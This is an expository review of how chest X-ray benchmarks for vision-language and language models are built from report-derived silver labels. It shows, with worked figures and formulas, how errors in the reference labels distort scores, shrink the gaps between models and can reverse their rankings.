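Ambiguous images can also hide real differences between a model and a radiologist. Elangovan and colleagues tested Gemini 3, a since-superseded Google model, on support devices. In images with a 3–2 split, its F1 was 0.75, slightly above the radiologists' 0.72. In unanimous images, it scored 0.76 and the radiologists scored 0.98. The pattern was similar for cardiomegaly. Gemini 3 nearly matched the radiologists overall (0.66 against 0.68) but scored 0.35 against their 0.70 in unanimous images. The cardiomegaly comparison is much weaker evidence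 because it depends on six positive cases.

A majority vote makes an image-based reference more stable, but it does not remove the ambiguity. A benchmark that publishes only the majority label gives a 3–2 decision the same weight as a unanimous one.

### Is the image label the truth?

Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues treat the expert reading of the image as the truth and the report label as an imperfect substitute. The case for this is strongest for findings that doctors define by their appearance. An enlarged heart is still enlarged if the radiologist does not mention it, so a model should not be penalized for detecting it. The expert labels also correspond to something visible, since a model the team trained on them had an AUROC of 0.853 on 308 images it had not seen.

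Fytas and colleagues argue that neither reference is better in general because each suits a different test. An image label records what a reader can recognize from the X-ray alone, which suits a test of visual detection. A report label records an interpretation that uses the patient's history and is meant to guide treatment, which suits a test of whether a model reaches the same clinical conclusion.

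This view fits pneumonia and consolidation well, because the patient's history is a legitimate part of the diagnosis, but it fits omissions less well. If a report does not mention atelectasis, the radiologist has not given a different answer, and the "no" in the benchmark comes from whoever filled in the blank. Most of the atelectasis cases that seem to be missing from the Cambridge reports are such omissions. Using only explicit negatives could avoid the problem, but would leave very few negatives for atelectasis.

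A third option is to give experts the image, the history and the report, and ask them about each finding directly. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues came close to this, since their radiologists had the report and any side views. Such a reference would omit fewer findings, and the experts would still have the context. But it would be less independent of the report, and the experts would still disagree about borderline heart sizes.

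The choice matters less when the question is broad. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* (Tang et al., 2020), three radiologists labeled 1,344 NIH X-rays as normal or abnormal. Their majority vote matched manually checked report labels in 98.4% of cases (kappa 0.97) and uncorrected software labels in 97.0% (kappa 0.94). The radiologists also agreed well with each other (average kappa 0.90), so these images may have included few borderline cases. A broad question also removes many of the disagreements found in Cambridge, because a report of "consolidation" and an image label of "lung opacity" both count as abnormal.

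## How silver labels are turned into tests for language models

Benchmark builders turn silver labels into three main kinds of test. In question answering, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) receives an X-ray and a question, and the labels supply the reference answer. In report generation, a model writes a report for an X-ray, and a labeler compares it with the radiologist's. In extraction, a language model receives only the text of a report and has to reproduce its existing structured labels.

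### From a scene graph to a question

Bae, Kyung and colleagues (2023), in *EHRXQA*, turned Chest ImaGenome into MIMIC-CXR-VQA, a set of 377,391 questions with stored answers ("VQA" stands for visual question answering). They did roughly the following:

1. Choose one frontal image from each study and convert its scene graph into 563 values. Each value is 1 if a certain finding is present at a certain location and 0 if it is absent.
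2. Carry findings up to broader terms. Pneumonia in the middle zone of the left lung also counts as pneumonia in the left lung, and lung cancer also counts as lung opacity.
3. Pick one of 48 templates, such as "Is there X in the Y?", and fill in a finding and a location.
4. Run a short program, written for that template, that calculates the answer from the 563 values.
5. Reword the question with one of the paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote for the template.

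The invented report about the right-sided effusion shows how errors reach the tests. The pipeline placed the right-sided consolidation in both lungs and missed the enlarged heart, which the radiologist had only implied. The table applies some of the templates to that report.

| Question | Answer from the silver labels | Answer from a careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| Is there consolidation in the left lung? | Yes | No |
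| Is the left lung abnormal? | Yes | No |
| Are there any abnormalities in both the left lung and the right lung? | Yes | No |
| List all anatomical locations related to consolidation. | Left lung, right lung | Right lung |
| List all anatomical findings only in the right lung but not in the left lung. | Pleural effusion | Pleural effusion, consolidation, lung opacity |
| Is there consolidation? | Yes | Yes |
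| Is there an enlarged cardiac silhouette? | No | Yes |
| Is there a rib fracture? | No | Unknown |

One misplaced consolidation makes the first five answers wrong. Only the question that doesn't depend on the side survives.

The last two answers are based on findings that the report does not mention. Each of an image's 563 values must be 0 or 1, so an unmentioned finding becomes a 0. The average report in Chest ImaGenome's gold set contains only about 33 statements about findings. Roughly 530 of the 563 values, or 94%, are therefore zeros that no radiologist stated.

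The training and validation questions use silver labels. The 13,793 test questions use the gold labels of 500 images, in which clinicians corrected many of the extraction errors. But the gold labels are also based on the reports, so an enlarged heart that the radiologist never mentioned is still a "no" in the test set.

Bae, Kyung and colleagues (2024) acknowledge on the public release page for *MIMIC-Ext-MIMIC-CXR-VQA* that the questions may inherit label errors from Chest ImaGenome. They present the gold test set as the remedy and credit it to four radiologists, but two clinicians checked the findings, and only one of them was a radiologist. The 2023 paper also mistakenly cites the annotators' agreement of 0.984 as evidence that the silver labels are reliable, as discussed earlier.

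About 11% of the test questions do not depend on the report's wording. They ask about the patient's sex, the direction of the view, or the width of the heart or upper mediastinum relative to the chest. The program calculates the widths from the bounding boxes. For the patient in the example, the benchmark could therefore store "yes" for whether the heart is wider than half the chest and "no" for whether it is enlarged.

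The best model that Bae and colleagues tested, a version of M3AE, correctly answered 70.2% of the validation questions, which have silver answers, and 69.2% of the test questions, which have gold ones. The similar scores are mildly reassuring about extraction errors, although the two sets contain different images. The comparison can't show the effect of omissions, because both sets treat them in the same way.

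Later users sometimes treat silver labels as gold. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CheXPO*, trained a model on these questions and described the stored answers as "gold standard", although the training answers are silver. They also had GPT-4o write an explanation supporting each stored answer, from the perspective of an expert looking at the image. GPT-4o could therefore have written a convincing explanation for a false "yes" about the left lung.

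### Questions about change

Medical-Diff-VQA, also called MIMIC-Diff-VQA, tests models on what has changed between two X-rays of the same patient. In *Expert Knowledge-Aware Image Difference Graph Representation Learning* (2023), Hu, Gu and colleagues built its 700,703 questions from 164,324 pairs of images. They wrote their own rules to extract findings from each report, with each finding's location, type and severity, instead of using Chest ImaGenome's labels. They refined the rules repeatedly by checking the output by hand and with other software. For questions about change, a program compares the findings from the two reports.

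Hu and colleagues divided the questions in the ratio 8:1:1, so the test answers come from the same rules as the training answers. Three people checked a random sample of 1,700 questions and answers against the reports and judged 1,657 of them correct (97.5%). The checkers' individual rates ranged from 95% to 98.9%, and the checker with the highest rate had the largest share of the sample. If these rates hold for the roughly 70,000 test questions, between about 800 and 3,500 of the stored answers are wrong.

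Comparing two lists can also make an omission look like a change. In the example that Hu and colleagues print, the stored answer is that the later image has "an additional finding of fracture". But the later report describes a "re demonstration" of rib fractures, so they had been seen before, and the earlier report doesn't mention them. The two exams may even be in the wrong order, since the "earlier" report describes the removal of a chest tube and the "later" one states that the tube has not moved.

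*EHRXQA* has the same weakness. Besides MIMIC-CXR-VQA, it contains questions that combine X-rays with other patient records, and some of these questions compare two exams. A program labels a finding "newly detected" if it is absent from the first exam and present in the second, and "resolved" in the reverse case. If the first report describes an enlarged heart and the second states only that nothing has changed, the program labels the enlarged heart "resolved". The test questions are meant to use gold labels, but the gold set contains checked findings only for each patient's first exam, so the findings for later exams must come from elsewhere, most likely the silver labels.

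The way researchers score these answers adds another problem. *Location-Aware Pretraining for Medical Difference Visual Question Answering* (Musinguzi, Han and Mitra, 2026) used only the questions about change and scored its model mainly by how closely the model's wording matched the stored answer. One measure, BLEU-4, counts the runs of one to four words that the two texts share. If the stored answer is "The main image has an additional finding of fracture" and a model writes "effusion" instead of "fracture", eight of the nine words match and BLEU-4 is 0.86 out of 1, although the only word with medical content is wrong. The best model in the study scored 0.594, which gives little idea of how often it named the right change.

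### Newer question sets

Question sets have become larger and more complex, but many still take their answers from reports. *A Structured, Tagged, and Localized Visual Question Answering Dataset* presents 42 million automatically generated questions and answers from MIMIC-CXR. *ChestX-Reasoner* (2025) tests a model's reasoning as well as its answer. GPT-4o wrote the reference reasoning from the clinical reports, and part of the score is the share of observations in the reference that also appear in the model's reasoning.

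*CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve question sets, including the recent ReXVQA and CXReasonBench. ReXVQA, by Pal, Lee and colleagues, has about 696,000 questions, each with a single stage and no marked region in the image. CXReasonBench has about 19,000 questions and leads the model through several stages, using outlines of organs. Its questions concern anatomy and measurements, such as the width of the mediastinum, so they avoid some of the ambiguity in report wording. They also leave out most lung diseases, which can rarely be judged from a single measurement.

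*CheXpercept*, by contrast, had experts examine the images. Software proposed outlines of seven kinds of abnormality in MIMIC-CXR images, and six medical experts kept only the outlines that followed the abnormality precisely. They also confirmed that the images without the abnormality lacked it, so the benchmark's "no" answers rest on an expert's reading of the image. Each expert then inspected a share of the 10,400 finished questions and corrected answers where necessary. Because the experts started from the software's proposals, their judgments may have been somewhat biased toward them.

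The questions are also worded to fit what an image can show. The model has to decide whether any consolidation is visible. Because diagnosing pneumonia also depends on the patient's history, the model is instead asked whether any finding *suggestive* of pneumonia is visible. Choi and colleagues tested 14 models and found that they did adequately only on this first stage. Accuracy fell sharply when the models had to judge or correct an outline.

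Experts can check test sets of moderate size. *VinDr-CXR-VQA* (2025) has 17,597 questions on 4,394 images, with bounding boxes that radiologists verified. Kiraly, Kohlberger and colleagues (2025) describe a smaller set in *Visual Question Answer evaluation dataset for MIMIC CXR*. They started from the labels released with MIMIC-CXR and wrote 224 questions for 48 test cases, and a radiologist curated the reference answers.

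### Answering without the image

A model can sometimes get the stored answer right without using the X-ray. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions from the MIMIC-CXR family. Five were vision-language models, two were language models that received only the question, and one was an image classifier.

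One of the text-only models, MedGemma-27B-text, was right 55.3% of the time.

| System | Receives the image | Accuracy, all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Yes | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Yes | 65.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Yes | 58.2 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | No | 55.3 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Yes | 47.9 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Yes | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | No | 40.7 |

The text-only model did well because of how the question set was put together. In one part, with 452 questions, every finding is present, so a program that always printed "yes" would score 100%. MedGemma-27B-text nearly always answers "yes" and scored 91.8% there, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B, which had the X-rays. On another part, where slightly more than half the answers are "no", the text-only model scored 46.4%.

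Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether the vision-language models used the image by keeping each question and swapping in another patient's X-ray. A model that relies on the image should change its answer if the new X-ray has the opposite label. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, so its answers never changed. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its correct answers about as often when the new X-ray had the same label as when it had the opposite one. The other three vision-language models and the image classifier responded to the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label.

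Errors in the labels may account for part of that half. The swaps rely on labels from reports, and some X-rays labeled as free of a finding will show it. A model that still answers "yes" for such an image is correct, but the test counts it as having ignored the image. Still, wrong labels cannot explain why a model answers "yes" to a picture of noise. In a separate test, two radiologists read a balanced set of 200 cases and scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the models scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. So the images contain much more usable information than the models extracted. The audit covered only open-weight models, and the strongest commercial ones might do better.

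Builders can reduce this problem by balancing the answers. Bae and colleagues sampled their questions so that the answers to each would vary as much as possible. A program that always gave the most common answer to each question scored 32.4% on their test set, less than half the score of the best model.

### Scoring a generated report

In report generation, the reference is the radiologist's whole report, not a stored answer to a single question. Two reports can describe the same X-ray in different words, so researchers often run a labeler on both the generated report and the reference and compare the labels. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects the common measures in one software package.

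CheXbert F1 uses the CheXbert labeler to assign the 14 CheXpert categories to the original report and the generated one, then calculates F1 with the original report's labels treated as correct. RadGraph F1 compares the words and relations that the RadGraph model marks in the two reports, so it can also detect a wrong location. The RadGraph F1 score depends on the implementation. An early version scored words and relations separately and averaged the two results, which can make a report look more accurate than it is.

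Suppose the radiologist wrote "Moderate right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." A model that writes "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." gets the size and side wrong but still has a perfect CheXbert F1, because its categories don't cover either. If the model instead correctly mentions an enlarged heart that the radiologist left out, its score falls.

In these tests, software labels both the reference report and the generated report, and its errors can raise or lower the model's score. For example, the CheXpert labeler marked the phrase "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" as a fracture. If both reports contain the phrase, the false labels match and the model gets credit for finding a fracture that neither report describes. If only the generated report contains it, the model loses credit for a correct sentence.

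Wang and colleagues designed their work on changes over time for this kind of test. Chest ImaGenome's silver labels are public, but the software that produced them is not, so it cannot be run on generated reports. Wang and colleagues therefore had Qwen2.5-32B label 95,169 follow-up reports from MIMIC-CXR and named the result L-MIMIC. They used its test portion to evaluate seven report generators: R2Gen, MedVersa, L_R2Gen, MLRG, HC-LLM, Maira2 and Libra. They checked whether each generated report described changes coherently and got their direction right. A fourth label, "unmentioned", handles irrelevant text that a generator may produce.

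L-MIMIC is a silver reference whose labels come from a language model, Qwen2.5-32B. These labels capture changes better than Chest ImaGenome's, but radiologists wrote all 500 reports used to check the model. The check therefore doesn't establish how accurately the model labels generated text, which may contain odd or contradictory sentences. The model also tends to choose "no change" in ambiguous cases, which could favour a generator that often writes "unchanged". Wang and colleagues caution that the labels reflect what radiologists documented, not the full clinical reality. They are less careful when they cite the wide use of the silver labels as support for the gold set, because wide use doesn't show that labels are accurate.

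### Whether the scores match radiologists' judgments

Xu and colleagues tested the measures against radiologists' counts of clinically significant errors in 624 generated texts, three for each of 208 studies. They used Kendall's tau, which compares the texts two at a time. Tau is −1 if the text with the higher score always has fewer errors, 0 if there is no relationship, and above 0 if higher scores go with more errors.

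| Measure | Kendall's tau | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | −0.183 | −0.246 to −0.122 |
| SRR-BERT | −0.133 | −0.193 to −0.071 |
| RadCliQ | −0.107 | −0.160 to −0.052 |
| RadGraph F1 | −0.011 | −0.068 to 0.048 |
| BLEU | 0.034 | −0.020 to 0.086 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.074 | 0.012 to 0.137 |

GREEN, which uses a language model to count errors, has the strongest relationship, but it is still weak. Excluding ties, it orders about 59% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. RadGraph F1 has no detectable relationship with the error counts, and a higher CheXbert F1 goes with slightly more errors.

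This result is limited evidence against CheXbert F1, because only 624 of the 194,376 pairs compare texts about the same study. The rest compare texts about different studies, such as a report on a healthy patient and one on a patient who has five abnormalities. A normal X-ray offers few opportunities for error but also few positive findings that could raise F1, which could produce the reversed relationship. When Xu and colleagues compared only texts about the same study, BLEU had a tau of −0.153, almost as good as GREEN's −0.195. But the BLEU result comes from only 89 studies, and neither CheXbert F1 nor RadGraph F1 was among the best three measures in that comparison.

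*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer measure that does considerably better. A language model first splits both reports into single findings, including normal ones, and matches the findings that concern the same thing. Rules and the language model then grade each difference by its importance. The main score is the number of clinically significant errors.

When RadMatch used an open 31-billion-parameter model as the judge, it agreed with radiologists more closely than earlier published measures did on three sets of chest X-ray reports and one set of CT reports. On one of the X-ray sets, it agreed with the radiologists as well as they agreed with each other. Radiologists also reviewed its individual decisions for 60 studies and confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors it had counted.

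Grading by importance probably helps. For the CT set, Corbière and colleagues planted errors that were all meant to be significant, but radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they logged as significant. CheXbert F1 does not weight by importance. RadMatch also gives credit for important negatives. For the lymphoma patient with a fever, the most useful statement was that there was no sign of pneumonia, and a score based only on positive findings would ignore it.

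None of these comparisons tests the reference report itself. In the CT study, the radiologists compared each text with the original report, not with the scan, and the error categories in *RadEval* also describe differences from a reference report. RadMatch treats an abnormality that is missing from the original report as absent. If a model correctly describes an enlarged heart that the radiologist left out, RadMatch counts an error, and a radiologist who has only the two texts would probably do the same. A measure can therefore agree almost perfectly with expert judgment and still penalize a model for describing the image correctly.

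Report generators can also be tested against a baseline that doesn't use the image. Corbière and colleagues compared 23 report generators with a fixed template that describes a normal patient. Several of the chest X-ray models beat the template. Most of the CT models made a larger number of significant errors than the template did, because they reported more unsupported findings than correct ones.

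### Extracting labels from text

In an extraction test, the score is how often a language model's labels match the stored ones. If the stored labels are silver, a correct answer can count as an error, as it would for the lymphoma patient whom CheXpert wrongly labeled with pneumonia.

A reference can also combine silver labels with expert-reviewed ones. Fink and colleagues compared four ways of labeling 2,923 template reports from 14 hospitals. The reports describe CT scans of the lungs, not chest X-rays. A rule-based program filled in a table for all the reports and flagged entries it could not interpret. Two senior radiologists, who did not see the language models' output, then reviewed the flagged entries. The other entries were left as the program had extracted them, and the resulting table became the reference.

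| Method | Reports with all 14 fields matching the reference (%) |
|---|---|
| Rules first, language model for flagged entries | 98.5 |
| Radiologists | 95.0 |
| Rules alone | 91.3 |
| Language model alone, average of 22 models | 85.1 |

The top method reached 98.5% accuracy on 2,923 reports, but some of its agreement with the reference was guaranteed, because both keep the program's answer for every entry the program did not flag. The rules alone matched the reference in 91.3% of reports, which left about 250 where the language model could make a difference. It corrected roughly five in six of those, which is a good result but covers far fewer reports than the overall accuracy figure suggests.

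The radiologists and the unaided language models had no such advantage. Any disagreement with an unflagged entry counted as their mistake, even if the program was wrong. The radiologists' 95.0% therefore measures their agreement with this table, and their true accuracy may be higher. The bias is probably small here, because rules work well on a template with fixed options. The same design would be riskier with free-text chest X-ray reports, where a program can misread a negation without raising a flag.

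Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, used a reference with no expert input. Their small language model, RAD-LINTER, checks for conflicts between a report and an image classifier's scores for nine findings. If the classifier gives effusion a high score and the report rules it out, RAD-LINTER should flag the pair.

Cheng and colleagues took two reports, one that affirms a finding and one that does not, and paired each with a high and a low classifier score from other patients. Two of the four pairs are consistent and two are not, so a model that ignores either the report or the score can get only half of them right. Because the scores stand in for the image, the test measures whether a model can compare two sources and does not measure whether it can read an X-ray.

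RAD-LINTER was right about 98.5% of the pairs, compared with 80.5% for a program that searches for keywords and negations. A rule-based labeler determined what each report states, both for the test and for the 1,816 training examples. A second labeler, a language model instructed to follow the first one's conventions, helped select reports on which the two agreed. Cheng and colleagues state that they validated neither labeler against clinicians' judgments. The 98.5% therefore mainly measures how well RAD-LINTER learned the first labeler's conventions. On a second test that did not require the two labelers to agree, accuracy fell to 93.4%, though that test also contained more reports with uncertain wording.

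## What errors in the reference do to scores and rankings

Any score against silver labels, including RAD-LINTER's 98.5%, measures agreement with a labeler. How far such a score is from the model's real accuracy depends on how often the labels are wrong and whether the model makes the same mistakes.

### Independent errors

Take a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. Let p be the share that the model answers correctly and q the share for which the stored answer is correct. Suppose also that the model is no more likely to be wrong where the stored answer is wrong than anywhere else. The model gets a point when both answers are right, which happens for a share pq of the questions. It also gets a point when both are wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same answer. That adds (1 − p)(1 − q):

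Observed score = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The table uses q = 0.94 and q = 0.80. These values are close to the F1 scores of Chest ImaGenome's silver findings and silver changes, respectively, although F1 and accuracy are different measures.

| Model's real accuracy (%) | Score if q = 0.94 (%) | Score if q = 0.80 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.0 | 80.0 |
| 95 | 89.6 | 77.0 |
| 90 | 85.2 | 74.0 |
| 70 | 67.6 | 62.0 |
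| 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The score rises linearly with real accuracy, so the better model still comes first as long as the reference is right more than half the time (q > 0.5). But errors in the reference shrink the gaps between models. At q = 0.94 the gaps shrink by 12%, so a 10-point lead becomes 8.8 points, and at q = 0.80 they shrink by 40%. If both models answer the same questions, detecting these smaller gaps takes about 30% more questions at q = 0.94 and nearly three times as many at q = 0.80.

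With four answer options, a model's wrong answer often differs from a wrong reference label, so the model gains fewer points by luck than it would with two options. If 6% of the reference labels are wrong, a perfect model still scores 94%, and gaps between models shrink by about 8% if the wrong answers are spread evenly across the incorrect options.

A reference answer is less reliable when it depends on many labels. *EHRXQA* includes questions such as how many patients had an abnormal mediastinum this year. If each label is right 94% of the time, all the labels behind an answer are right 73% of the time for five images and 29% for twenty. Bae and colleagues report that their system correctly answered 39.6% of questions about several images of one patient and 1.7% of questions about a group of patients. They attribute the decline to the number of images the model has to interpret. That is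 probably the main cause, but the reference answers also become less reliable as the number of images grows.

### The F1 of a perfect system

F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of findings on both the system's list and the reference list, FP the number only on the system's list, and FN the number only on the reference list. Swapping the two lists swaps FP and FN, so F1 stays the same.

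The F1 scores that Wu and colleagues measured for their silver labels therefore also apply when the silver labels are the reference. A system that matched the gold set exactly would score 0.939 against the silver findings for the same reports and 0.796 against the silver changes, while a copy of the silver pipeline would score 1 on both.

Scoring a perfect system against the pipeline's labels also swaps the pipeline's precision and recall. At report level, the pipeline finds 76.2% of the gold changes, so the perfect system's precision would be only 76.2%. Nearly a quarter of the changes the system correctly reported would count as false alarms because the pipeline had missed them.

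These figures are ceilings only for a system that doesn't share the pipeline's errors. A model with an F1 of 0.85 against the silver changes would have outscored the clinicians' labels, but only by repeating some of those errors.

The ceiling also affects how to interpret a result from Wu and colleagues. Their model for telling from two X-rays whether fluid in a lung had improved or worsened was right in 75.3% of cases. The test had 2,987 examples, far more than the gold set could supply for this question, so the reference answers must be silver. About 17% of the changes in the silver set are wrong in some respect, such as the location, the finding or the direction, so some of the model's apparent errors are probably correct answers.

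Bae and colleagues did not expect any model to reach 100% on their questions, because even radiologists misread X-rays. They built a separate image classifier for the simplest questions and divided each model's AUROC by the classifier's. The best model's ratio was 1.05. The ratio adjusts for hard questions, but it can't separate difficult images from wrong reference answers, since both lower the classifier's AUROC.

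*Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, a study of Japanese case reports, suggests that errors in gold labels may also limit the F1 a model can reach. The study rechecked 200 test cases and found that eight (4%) needed a correction to a gold label.

### How the less accurate model can come first

A benchmark can rank two models in the wrong order when one of them shares the reference's errors. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and 600 of its reference answers are wrong. Model A is right 94% of the time, and its errors are independent of the reference's. Model B repeats 300 of the reference's errors and makes 500 others, so it is right 92% of the time.

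| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 600 | 800 |
| Wrong answers that match a wrong stored answer | 36 | 300 |
| Wrong answers where the stored answer is right | 564 | 500 |
| Right answers where the stored answer is wrong | 564 | 300 |
| Real accuracy | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| Score | 88.7% | 92.0% |

Model B is two points less accurate but scores 3.3 points higher. The same arithmetic works for any model on yes-or-no questions. Where the stored answer is wrong, a right answer loses a point and a wrong answer gains one, so:

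Score = real accuracy − reference error rate + 2 × share of questions on which both are wrong

For Model B, this is 92 − 6 + 2 × 3 = 92. Its score equals its real accuracy only because it shares exactly half of the reference's errors. A model that shares more than half gets a score that is too high. With the same 800 wrong answers, Model B would still rank above Model A if only about 137 of them matched the reference's 600 errors, or 23%.

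A reversal is also possible with realistic figures. Wang and colleagues published precision and recall for spotting changes, which are enough to calculate what their five open language models would have scored against the silver labels. The result depends on whether the models miss the same sentences as the pipeline.

| Model | F1 against gold (%) | F1 against silver if the misses are independent (%) | F1 against silver if the pipeline also missed every sentence the model missed (%) |
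|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | 94.0 | 77.4 | 79.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | 93.2 | 77.0 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 91.8 | 76.4 | 86.0 |
| MedResearcher-R1-32B | 90.5 | 75.4 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.5 | 74.6 | 87.7 |

Only the first column of scores is measured. In the second, the models rank in the same order as against the gold labels, but the gap between first and last falls from 4.5 points to 2.8. In the third, the order is reversed, apart from a tie at the top. The pipeline misses nearly three in ten of the changes, so when a model finds them, its correct findings are counted as false alarms, while a more cautious model looks precise.

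The truth is probably between the two silver columns, because a sentence that is hard for the rules may be easy for a language model. But moving about a quarter of the way from one column to the other would put Qwen2.5-72B ahead of Llama3.3-70B.

### Where shared errors come from

The most direct way for a model to pick up a labeler's errors is to train on its silver labels, because the model can learn errors that the labeler makes consistently. *ChestPheNoT* learned from CheXbert's labels to treat many "stable" findings as uncertain, which a test set labeled by CheXbert would have counted as correct. ChestPheNoT's developers avoided this problem by testing on expert-labeled reports and keeping those patients out of the silver training data.

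Random errors are less of a concern. A model may memorise wrong labels from its training data, as *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* points out, but this doesn't help it predict random errors in new cases.

*Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning* studied systematic label errors by making the boxes around hardened plaque on dental X-rays consistently too small or too large. A model trained on oversized boxes will tend to draw oversized boxes, and it will look accurate if the test boxes are oversized too. The study concludes that testing on noisy data may hide the effects of noisy training data.

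A model's input also limits which of the reference's errors it can learn. A language model that reads reports can learn to repeat CheXpert's mistakes on unusual negations. An image model never receives the wording, so it can reproduce these mistakes only by chance. But it may learn errors that correlate with something visible in the image. For example, an image model trained on Chest ImaGenome's silver labels could learn to report consolidation in both lungs when only one is affected.

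Image models can also learn to omit the findings that radiologists tend to leave out of reports. *TRIAGE*, a work on assessing clinical AI, warns that a model may appear accurate because it reproduces past clinical bias, and that this can hide unequal performance between groups of patients. Suppose reports mention 95% of the enlarged hearts in one group and 80% in another. Scored against labels from these reports, a perfect model would seem to raise more false alarms in the second group, while a model that had learned the omissions would look equally good in both.

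A model and a reference can share an automatic labeler's conventions even when people labeled the reference. Dorfner and colleagues used a second set of reports, from their own institution, which two medical students labeled according to the CheXpert labeler's rules. CheXbert and the CheXpert labeler already follow those rules, which probably gives them an advantage over a language model that has to infer the rules from a prompt.

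Two sources can also make the same mistakes because some cases are difficult. *CheXTemporal* (2026) is a dataset of changes between X-rays, with silver labels from MedGemma-27B. When a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labeled some of the same cases, 73.8% of the disagreements between the models were about whether a finding was stable or had changed. The share was similar (78%) for disagreements between radiologists on the gold set. Errors by both models and radiologists probably cluster in these borderline cases.

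Suppose the reference and the model are each wrong on 6% of questions, and both make two thirds of their errors on the hardest tenth. Apart from this shared difficulty, their errors are independent. The model would then score 91.3%, compared with 88.7% if both sets of errors were spread evenly across all questions.

A benchmark can also leave out what the labeler missed. MS-CXR-T is a set of image pairs with labels for change, which Chest ImaGenome's pipeline extracted and a radiologist then accepted or rejected. The review removes false changes, but it can't add the ones the pipeline missed. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) uses this set to check a program that labels changes in reports, and finds a kappa of 0.89. This is good agreement, but only on changes that were clear enough for the pipeline's rules to detect. It says little about how the program would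 do on other changes, and finding them wouldn't raise a better program's score.

### Rare findings

When a finding is rare, errors in the reference can lower a model's measured sensitivity much more than its overall accuracy. Suppose 10,000 patients have X-rays and 1,000 of them have pneumonia. The reference labels all 1,000 correctly, but it also marks pneumonia in 450 (5%) of the 9,000 patients without it. A perfect model would disagree with the reference on those 450 patients. Its measured accuracy would be 95.5%, but its measured sensitivity would be 69% (1,000 out of 1,450).

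If the model's errors are independent of the reference's among patients with the finding, and also among those without it, the general formula is:

Apparent sensitivity = [π × Se × Se′ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp′)] / [π × Se′ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp′)]

Here π is the prevalence, Se and Sp are the model's real sensitivity and specificity, and Se′ and Sp′ are those of the reference. For a perfect model, the formula reduces to the reference's precision. The table gives the apparent sensitivity of a perfect model when the reference misses no cases.

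| Prevalence | Reference specificity 99% | Reference specificity 95% | Reference specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 9% |
| 4% | 81% | 45% | 29% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 53% |
| 30% | 98% | 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 91% |

If the true prevalence of fracture in MIMIC-CXR were 1.7%, as the software labels suggest, and the reference had a specificity of 99%, a perfect model would appear to miss more than a third of the fractures.

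A simulation study from June 2025 examined this problem for labels extracted by large language models. It used 10,000 artificial cases and varied the prevalence, the accuracy of the labels and the accuracy of the diagnostic model, with 5,000 random trials for each setting. At 10% prevalence, a perfect model had an apparent sensitivity of 69% when the labels had a specificity of 95%, and 53% when they had a specificity of 90%. (The study's abstract gives 53% for a specificity of 95%, which contradicts both its own results and the formula.)

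In the trials, apparent performance was usually below real performance. The study therefore recommends prompts that avoid false positives when a finding is rare and missed cases when it is common. This is sensible advice, but the simulation assumes that the labeler and the diagnostic model err independently. If they share errors, apparent performance can exceed real performance.

Missed cases in the reference mainly affect apparent specificity. Suppose 30% of patients have an enlarged heart, reports mention only half of these, and a benchmark builder turns every blank into a "no". A perfect model would still have an apparent sensitivity of 100%, because every heart the reference marks as enlarged really is enlarged. But its apparent specificity would be 82%, because the enlarged hearts that the reports leave out would count as false alarms.

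The AUROC has a similar problem. Fytas and colleagues chose it because it doesn't depend on how common a finding is, but that holds only when the labels are correct. Wrong labels put real negatives in the positive group, and their share of that group depends on prevalence. With a reference that misses no cases and has a specificity of 95%, a perfect classifier would have an AUROC of 0.84 at 10% prevalence and 0.58 at 1%. If the errors are independent, the models still rank in the right order, but their scores are much closer together.

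Sensitivity can also change a great deal without any labeling mistake. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* describes a test in which Kim and colleagues scored one algorithm against two references. Its sensitivity was 82.7% against radiologists' consensus on the X-rays and 69.6% against a reference based on CT scans, which included very subtle abnormalities that are hard to see on an X-ray. Comparing one algorithm's 82.7% with another's 69.6% would therefore be meaningless if the references differed.

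### Cases where experts disagree

Measured gaps between models shrink most where the reference labels are least reliable. If the labels for a group of difficult questions are right only 60% of the time, a model whose true accuracy on them improves by 10 points gains only two points in measured accuracy. A benchmark score can therefore fail to reflect most of the progress on the cases where better models would be most useful.

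Elangovan and colleagues describe this effect with a simple model of the majority votes in the CheXpert test set. They assume that if three of five radiologists see a finding, another radiologist has a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority, and so an expected accuracy of 60% on such images, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The assumption holds up reasonably well. Across the findings, the three additional radiologists averaged 63% accuracy on images with a 3–2 split and 95% on images with a unanimous vote.

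The expected F1 is lower still if the finding is rare. When a share m of the images is positive by majority vote and an expert agrees with the majority with probability p, it is:

Expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

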